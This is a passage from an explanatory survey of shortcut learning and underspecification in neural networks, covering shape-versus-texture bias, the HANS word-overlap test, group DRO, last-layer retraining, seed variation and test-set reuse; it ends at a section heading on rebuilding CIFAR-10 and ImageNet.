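In most photographs, an object's shape and surface texture indicate the same label, as shape and location did in the star-and-moon images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They took 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures from 16 everyday categories, using only images that all four networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

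People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. When their answer matched either cue, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on these, but such images look so unlike photographs that a network might fail on them whatever cue it uses. The conflict images look more natural, so that explanation is less likely for the results on them.

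Classifying ImageNet photographs may not require much knowledge of shape. A version of ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of the validation photographs. Such patches are far too small to show the outline of most objects.

### Problems with the conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) gave three reasons to doubt the comparison. Style transfer carried over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spread the texture across the background, so texture filled more of the image than shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

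Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the cues in the conflict images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People who can't tell what a texture represents are unlikely to choose it, so part of their preference for shape may come from poor images.

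The networks' preference also depends on which answers they are allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, CNNs on average identified the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. By these averages, texture's share of the correctly identified cues was 84% with all the labels and 60% with the restricted set. This share also doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue, because a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same share as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

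Kim and colleagues therefore built a new test from 6,000 images that isolate either shape or texture as far as possible. They chose categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, or by texture, such as strawberries. Their score is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct label among all the network's guesses. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. However, the new test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, for categories chosen because one cue is distinctive, while the conflict images show which cue the network follows when both are present.

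### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy networks lost when a cue was missing from ordinary photographs, using 800 images from 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

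| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

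Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, came closest to people. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the large difference between them on the finer shuffle must come from how they were trained.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable, because the transformations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the smoothing.

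Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every image with the same hand-designed features and calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their measure of damage is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

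A Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy when blurring removed texture than when distortion removed shape. This reversed the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the transformations, so matching the damage may not explain the reversal. They replaced shuffling, which creates artificial edges between the pieces, with a distortion that smoothly bends the image. In a pilot test at fixed settings, before any matching, four of their five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blurring. Bending leaves many local contours connected, so it may spare the local shape that mattered most in the shuffling experiment. SDI also depends on the hand-designed features, which may not measure how much the damage affects a network or a person.

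These experiments show that whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture depends on the training method and the data, so they do not settle the question in general. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on satellite images and found that it depended much more on texture there, while networks for medical images tended to depend on colour. Fields and housing estates differ in texture in satellite images, so using texture may be part of the intended solution.

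### Word overlap in language inference

Researchers can diagnose a suspected shortcut more cleanly when it gives definite wrong answers. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

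The overlap rule worked well on MNLI, a standard dataset with about 393,000 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could handle these with another simple rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

The HANS stress test contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. It tests whether models assume that one sentence entails another when their words overlap, or follow one of two narrower versions of this rule. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models that did well on MNLI's own test set were nearly always right on the first half. On the second half, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%.

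Difficulty alone can't explain why the models failed only on the half of HANS where the suspected rule gives the wrong answer. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, but their accuracy was about the same on both halves, at 75% and 77%.

One of the models was BERT, a language network pretrained on a large body of text and then trained on MNLI. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Other work had found that BERT could handle grammar that requires telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues thought it probably had the relevant information but had not learned from MNLI how to use it.

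### Finding shortcuts without naming them first

McCoy and colleagues had to guess the shortcut before they could test for it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated that step for text classifiers. Their method gives a language model batches of unlabelled examples and asks for surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. The model writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK then keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the training data.

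A pattern that predicts the label in the data may not influence a trained classifier, so UNMASK also tests the effect of removing it. GPT-4o edits a text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and Qwen3-32B checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably across many such edits, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut the classifier uses. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

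On MNLI, UNMASK found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, used six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten in the data, but neither network relied on it. A search based only on correlations would have reported it as one of the most serious shortcuts.

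Ravuru and Srivastava also used sentiment classification to check the opposite case, in which words that strongly predict the label, such as those expressing approval or disapproval, are also what the task is about. None of the 13 patterns they could test on two sets of reviews counted as a shortcut.

The method finds only patterns that a short piece of code can express, so it would miss a vague difference in style or topic. An edit may also remove several patterns at once, in which case its effect is an upper limit for any one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa, which are old networks, because earlier research had identified many of their shortcuts.

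UNMASK still needs information about the intended solution, although no person labels the patterns. The language models provide this information by judging what the task requires and whether an edit has changed the correct answer.

### Making the shortcut fail in training

The most direct intervention is to add training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI, an increase of about 8%. Most of the retrained models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The exception was a model that ignores word order and so could not solve some of the cases, regardless of its training data.

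Another 30,000 ordinary MNLI pairs would have done far less to discourage the word-overlap rule. In the original proportions, about 20 of them would contradict the rule and 165 would support it, whereas 15,000 of the HANS-like pairs contradicted one of the three overlap rules.

Training on thousands of correctly labelled exceptions to the shortcut only partly repaired BERT. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT handled some of them correctly and failed on others. It scored 0% on passive sentences where the answer was "yes", probably because it had learned a new unintended rule from the added data, which contained many passives where the answer was "no".

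Geirhos and colleagues removed a cue instead of adding exceptions. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape in 81% of its decisions on the conflict images, compared with 22% after training on ordinary ImageNet. The network limited to 9 by 9 patches scored 70% on ordinary ImageNet, but 10% when they trained and tested it on the repainted version.

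This intervention needs no extra labels, but somebody has to decide that texture is the cue to remove. The network trained only on repainted images classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and then briefly on ordinary ones gave 76.7%, and it improved performance on a separate task of locating objects. The network trained only on repainted images was also more robust to most kinds of distortion, though not to blurring. Its preference for shape may not be the reason, because Burgert and colleagues cite evidence that training on repainted images can itself make networks more robust.

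### Protecting the worst group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset with a planted spurious cue, the background. They cut birds out of one set of photographs and placed them on backgrounds from another. Just 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network that got only those 56 wrong would have an average error of 1.2%. With twice as many images of the same kind, there would be about 112 waterbirds on land, but they would still make up 1.2% of the training set.

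*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that the groups appear in different proportions in the training and test sets. A plain average over the 5,794 test images is therefore not an i.i.d. score, so researchers have to adjust for the difference or report each group separately.

Sagawa and colleagues divided the data into groups by label and spurious attribute, which gives four groups for Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Their alternative, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the worst group:

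$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, ℓ is the loss and *P*_g is the distribution of group *g*. A network with a low worst-group loss also has a low average loss on every mixture of the groups, because the average over a mixture can't be higher than the loss on its worst group. The relevant distributions are specified explicitly from the start.

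They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI (where the spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "never"). The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training: average, worst group | Group DRO: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3%, 60.0% | 97.4%, 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 95.7%, 21.3% | 96.6%, 84.6% |
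| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8%, 6.7% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8%, 41.1% | 94.7%, 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 95.8%, 37.8% | 93.5%, 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6%, 25.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| MNLI, standard | 82.5%, 65.7% | 82.0%, 66.4% |
| MNLI, early stopping | 82.8%, 66.0% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

With standard settings, the new objective made no difference on CelebA and little on MNLI. The networks could fit nearly every training example, including the exceptions, so the training loss was close to zero in every group, leaving almost nothing to improve in the worst one.

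The usual remedies for overfitting made ordinary training worse for the rare birds. With a strong penalty on large weights, the network could no longer memorise the exceptions. Training favoured average accuracy over these exceptions, and accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% even on the training images. With group DRO, the same penalty helped, because neglecting a group no longer improved the training objective. The networks needed both the penalty, to prevent memorisation, and the new objective, to change which errors training allowed.

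Some memorisation remained. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was still 15.4 points for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried giving small groups extra priority, in proportion to 1/√*n*_g, where *n*_g is the number of examples in the group.

To use group DRO, researchers must identify the spurious attribute in advance and have a group label for every training example. The trained model doesn't need the attribute to classify new images. For Waterbirds, these labels were already available because the researchers had chosen the backgrounds, but for most datasets somebody would have to produce them.

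### Retraining only the last layer

A network can fail to use a core feature because it never learned the feature or because it gives the feature too little weight. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting, a method that helps to distinguish these cases. They froze every layer of a trained network except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the internal features, and refitted that layer on data in which the spurious cue no longer predicted the label.

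Suppose a network's internal features include both softness and crate colour, but its last layer puts nearly all the weight on colour. Refitting that layer on papayas that show every combination of the two cues equally often would move the weight to softness. If softness were missing from the internal features, no choice of last-layer weights could recover it. So when refitting works, the earlier layers must already have contained information about the core feature.

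Ravuru and Srivastava tested the method on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of groups such as religions or genders can become a spurious cue for toxicity. They used the patterns UNMASK found to balance the data. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

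On MNLI, the same method was no better than ordinary training for RoBERTa. For BERT, it lowered accuracy on MNLI's own test by 3.4 points without making the network more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a fixed network can't adjust grammatical patterns that are spread over three labels. A method that changed the whole network worked better there. It trains a small model on the shortcuts alone and combines it with the main network, so the main network gains less from learning what the small model already predicts. With extra weighting by group, this raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%. Always answering "yes" would score 50%, so the network relied less on the shortcut but was still far from solving the task.

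The success on CivilComments suggests that BERT had the core information and underused it, but it does not show when BERT acquired that information. Much of it may have come from pretraining on other text. Pretraining could then reconcile the result with simplicity bias, which can stop a network from learning a harder cue at all when it is trained from scratch.

The method needs less information than group DRO, because only the data for the last layer have to be balanced, but whoever uses it must still know what to balance. Li and colleagues tried a version that balanced only the labels, in networks trained from scratch. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9%, probably because blond hair is the rarer label and blond men are the rarest group. On Waterbirds, accuracy stayed at about 32%.

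### Training models that must differ

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for several solutions instead of trying to correct one. They train a set of networks with the same architecture on the same data, and penalise any two that respond to the same changes in an input. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) describes how a network's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For two networks, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

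$$\cos^2\big(\nabla f_1(x), \nabla f_2(x)\big)$$

It is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point along the same line.

Suppose softness and crate colour always agree in the training papayas. One network might give colour a weight of 2 and softness a weight of 1. A second network with a weight of −1 for colour and 2 for softness would incur no penalty, because the products of the two networks' weights, −2 for colour and 2 for softness, sum to zero. Both networks classify every training papaya correctly. For a soft papaya in a green crate, the first gives a score of −1 and classifies it as "not tasty", while the second gives a score of 3 and classifies it as "tasty".

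With images, two networks could also avoid the penalty by responding to meaningless changes in single pixels that never occur in photographs. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the kinds of variation found in natural images. They learn these kinds of variation from unlabelled images, ideally similar to those the networks will be used on.

In one demonstration, three networks that answered questions about photographs gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the image. Ordinary training would have produced a single network, without revealing the alternatives.

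Teney and colleagues say that, after finding the alternative networks, someone must still supply a way to select the intended one, such as a validation set from another distribution or an expert's judgement. This can take very little information. For example, one correctly labelled soft papaya in a green crate is enough to choose between the two networks above.

### Modelling the whole input

Li and colleagues used generative classifiers, which have to model the bird as well as the background and need no information about the spurious cue. They chose all settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data and trained every network from scratch. Besides the large gain on Waterbirds, they raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 50.5% to 69.4%. On satellite images from later years than the training data, accuracy in the worst region rose from 27.5% to 35.8%.

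On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 86.0% for group DRO, which had the advantage of pretrained networks and group labels.

The method still assumes something about the intended solution. Li and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers favour features that agree with the label as consistently as possible. This is the right preference when softness is always correct and crate colour is correct 95% of the time. But suppose softness is correct 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

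$$P(y\mid x) \propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

so a generative classifier that had modelled the first stall perfectly would reach exactly the same probabilities as a perfect ordinary classifier. It would also go by crate colour. Generative training can change which cues a network learns, but it can't remove a structural conflict.

### When nobody can name the cue

Group labels and counterexamples help because researchers already know which cue will fail. In domain generalisation, researchers train a network on data from several sources, or domains, such as photographs and drawings, and want it to work on a new one. They know which domain each training example comes from, but not which cue will fail in the new domain.

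By 2020, researchers had proposed many specialised methods for this problem. That year, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a collection of datasets and code for comparing these methods under the same conditions. They found that ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods when tuned with equal care, so much of the earlier progress had apparently come from better tuning. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among the models it produces.

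Underspecification makes it difficult to choose a model for another distribution. Teney and colleagues point out that ordinary validation data can't identify the best one without further assumptions. Researchers who tune on examples from the new domain instead give the method information it would not have in use.

Li and colleagues found a similar result for methods meant to infer the exceptions from a network's own mistakes. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one to identify the examples that need attention. With settings chosen on ordinary validation data, their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were 32.9% and 28.9%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training. On CelebA, both did worse than ordinary training.

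## Retraining the same model with different random seeds

Ordinary validation data cannot distinguish between models that perform equally well on the training distribution. A developer who trains one model therefore doesn't know what other models the same procedure might have produced, but can find out by running it again with a different seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In a typical image network, the seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training examples and any random alterations to them.

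Very small changes can produce a different network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained thousands of small networks on CIFAR-10. In long training runs, varying only the initialisation, the data order or the data augmentation caused about as much variation in test accuracy as varying all three. Even multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 produced networks whose predictions differed almost as often as those of networks with unrelated seeds.

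### Spread and uniform drop

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training a model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the seed. They confirmed that the i.i.d. scores were nearly equal, then compared the models on stress tests suited to the application.

Suppose ten models trained on the tied papaya cues all score 100% at the first stall. If four of them score 100% at the second stall and six score 50%, the training procedure didn't determine which cue a model learned. If all ten score 50%, retraining can't show whether the cause is structural conflict, a shared inductive bias or fruit that is harder to judge.

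A difference in stress-test scores is not conclusive by itself, so D'Amour and colleagues made three further checks. They compared the spread in stress-test scores with the spread in i.i.d. scores, tested whether i.i.d. scores predicted stress-test scores, and looked for systematic differences between models that chance could not explain. If stress-test scores closely followed the small differences in i.i.d. scores, the models could not be treated as performing equally well on i.i.d. data.

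### Epidemics and genetic scores

Their first example is the epidemic model in which early case counts determine only the growth rate, *g* = β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* the number of days people stay infectious. In a population of *N* people, the peak number of infections, *I*ₘₐₓ, depends on the product β*D*, which is the number of people each early case infects:

$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

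Since β*D* = 1 + *gD*, the same growth rate can lead to a small or large peak, depending on *D*. At a growth rate of 0.2 per day, doubling *D* from 10 days to 20 raises the peak from 30% of the population to 48%.

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with this model and fitted β and *D* to the early infections by gradient descent. The starting value of *D* determined which pair of values the fit returned. Two fits could match the early data identically but predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

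The second example uses real data. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Some variants are so highly correlated that they are almost interchangeable as predictors, so researchers usually group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from UK Biobank data, using different variants to represent the clusters.

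All 1,000 predictors did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the predictors ranked in the same order on both. A standard method for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and no better on the other group. These predictors were linear and differed in their inputs, not their seeds, so underspecification also occurs outside neural networks.

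### Image classifiers

For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, varying the seed and the initial values of the new weights. The stress tests included ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions to ImageNet photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs in percentage points, with the corruptions at full strength.

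| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.11 | 86.2% ± 0.09 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy across runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted images. BiT scored higher than ResNet-50 on every test, but its scores also varied between runs, and they varied more than ResNet-50's on images with changed contrast.

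However, the spread is much smaller than the average drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, and a run two standard deviations above the mean would still score below 25%. Choosing the best seed would recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. Most of the failure is common to all 50 networks, but the experiment doesn't show whether they share a shortcut or pixelation destroys information that any network would need.

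Some networks seem to be genuinely better than others on ObjectNet, although the spread is small. D'Amour and colleagues compared it with the spread they would expect if errors fell at random among the networks. For ResNet-50, chance would produce a spread this large about 0.2% of the time on ObjectNet, compared with 20% for the spread on ImageNet.

Combining networks is a common way to deal with variation between runs. On pixelated images, averaging the predictions of all 50 networks never beat the best single network, but a developer can only identify that network by testing on such images.

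### Lucky seeds and better networks

Jordan worked out how much of the variation between runs is an accident of the test set. Let *e*ᵢ(*h*) be 1 if network *h* gets test example *i* wrong and 0 otherwise. If errors on different examples were independent across runs, the variance of the test error would be the sum of the variances of the *e*ᵢ divided by *n*². Any extra variance indicates that some networks are better than others on the whole distribution. The estimate of the variance in true risk is

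$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_h[L_T(h)] - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}_h[e_i(h)]\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, Jordan trained 60,000 networks for 64 passes through the data. Their average test accuracy was 94.42%, and the best scored above 95%. But when Jordan split the test set in two, the networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. Picking the best seed by its score on this test set would mostly have overfitted the test set.

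Accuracy varied more between runs on shifted data. Across 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet's own distribution, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. With a standard deviation of 0.257, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average. These differences are modest, and Jordan says the reason they appear on shifted data is unknown.

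A network that did well on one kind of shifted data did not necessarily do well on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, for example, was essentially unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet. A developer therefore can't use a single stress test to pick a seed that is robust in general.

### Retinas, skin and kidneys

D'Amour and colleagues also retrained three medical models. The first detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times and tested each copy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Scores varied more for this camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed for the new one.

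The evidence from the second model, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Accuracy on some skin types varied between runs more than overall accuracy did, but these groups were also smaller. D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types, and only one showed variation that sampling noise could not readily explain (*p* = 0.03). If the tests were independent, at least one such result would occur by chance about 11% of the time. They call this analysis exploratory.

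The third model uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood creatinine levels. Hospitals usually measure creatinine in routine morning tests, while patients who need closer monitoring may have extra tests later. In the data, kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, but more common among patients tested after noon. The time of a test therefore helps predict kidney injury for reasons that depend on the hospital's routine.

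They trained 15 versions, using three kinds of network and five seeds for each. They then shifted the recorded times by a fixed amount and, in a second test, also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and differed more from one another, especially when both changes were made. In two models that differed only in their seed, the changes reversed many decisions, but mostly at different points in patients' records for each model.

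In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day matched the i.i.d. performance of the others. Reliance on the time of day was therefore probably due to underspecification, not structural conflict.

### One hundred versions of BERT

Language models can vary much more. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a language inference dataset. Only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples differed. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI data, and pairs of versions gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

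They then tested the models on HANS, the stress test for the word-overlap rule. The table shows accuracy on five kinds of sentence pair for which the rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Sentence type | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
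| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

In the original HANS experiments, BERT scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped. With another seed, it might have scored 66%, so that result described one trained network and not BERT in general. However, all 100 versions failed on passives.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle at many points with equally low loss, and that small random differences determine where it ends up. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and others that the versions that did well on the overlap examples lie in a different basin of the loss from those that did badly, so the weights can't easily move from one group to the other without passing through settings that fit the training data worse.

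McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained network. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the pretraining too, training five copies of the larger version of BERT from scratch and fine-tuning each 20 times on MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI's standard test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so choosing the model with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped find one that did well on HANS. The pretraining seed also affected performance on HANS and many other stress tests, even after fine-tuning.

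They found similar variation in gender stereotypes. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking". For each profession, they measured whether the model rated it closer to "a woman" or "a man", and compared the results with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, but scores on the main task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. A model could therefore have weak stereotypes and still perform as well, or nearly as well, on the main task.

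### Newer language models

There are few such comparisons for large language models because even fine-tuning them repeatedly is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. It used three seeds to study whether randomness changes models' cognitive biases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on two standard sets of language tasks. On the least stable task, scores had a variance of 18.22 across seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. These are ordinary benchmark scores, so they show that training is unstable but don't show underspecification.

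The distinction matters because D'Amour and colleagues' method requires models with equal i.i.d. scores. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. If some runs of the larger model are worse at the task itself, the spread in their stress-test scores may reflect only that.

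Such instability also affects comparisons between training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed, to see how large a difference between two methods must be to be meaningful. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. Researchers who run each method only once can therefore conclude that one is better when it only had a lucky seed.

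*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) comes closer to testing underspecification. It compared seven pretraining seeds across 98 fine-tuning runs and attributed 89.9% of the variation in generalisation after fine-tuning to the pretraining seed. In another experiment, 266 pretrained models had almost the same loss on held-out data, the usual measure of pretraining quality, but still generalised very differently after fine-tuning.

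The paper also combined the starting weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from each of the others. A seed's original result didn't predict how well its starting weights would work with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights. Developers therefore couldn't have reused either one from a successful seed and expected another good result. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that pretraining matters. However, retraining a model hundreds of times is practical only for models far smaller than the largest current systems.

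### Solutions that no seed finds

Changing the seed reaches only some of the models with equally good i.i.d. scores. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size or data representation would reveal many more. Teney and colleagues note that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different networks. By forcing networks to differ, they found predictive features that ordinary training had missed. A small spread in results across seeds therefore doesn't show that the data determine the solution.

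Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence when there are few of them. If a procedure finds the intended rule with probability *q*, then *k* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If all of 10 runs miss the rule, *q* could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If all of 100 runs miss it, the upper limit is about 3%.

Training with more seeds doesn't help if the inductive bias leads every run to the same shortcut. All 100 versions of BERT failed on passives, and the image networks trained on digits placed above vehicles all ignored the vehicles. In both cases the results varied little between seeds, so a developer who took a low spread as a sign of reliability would have trusted the networks.

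## Testing existing models on newly collected data

Researchers can collect new test data and run existing models on it without retraining them. If the models score lower on the new data, two main explanations are possible. Researchers may have tuned the models to the old test set by reusing it for years, or the new data may differ from the old in ways that affect the scores.

### Three parts of a lower score

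Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the change in error into three parts. If *T* is the old test set, from distribution *D*, and *T′* is the new one, from *D′*, then

$$L_{T'}(h) - L_T(h) = \underbrace{[L_D(h) - L_T(h)]}_{\text{reuse}} + \underbrace{[L_{D'}(h) - L_D(h)]}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{[L_{T'}(h) - L_{D'}(h)]}_{\text{chance}}$$

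The first part grows when researchers choose models by their scores on *T*. The last part is sampling error, because nobody had seen *T′* when they built the models. With 10,000 test images, this error is unlikely to exceed one percentage point.

We can't separate the first part from the second by looking at a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models from a decade of research. Later models had benefited from more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If reusing the test set were the main cause of the drop, progress on the old test set should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new one.

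### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

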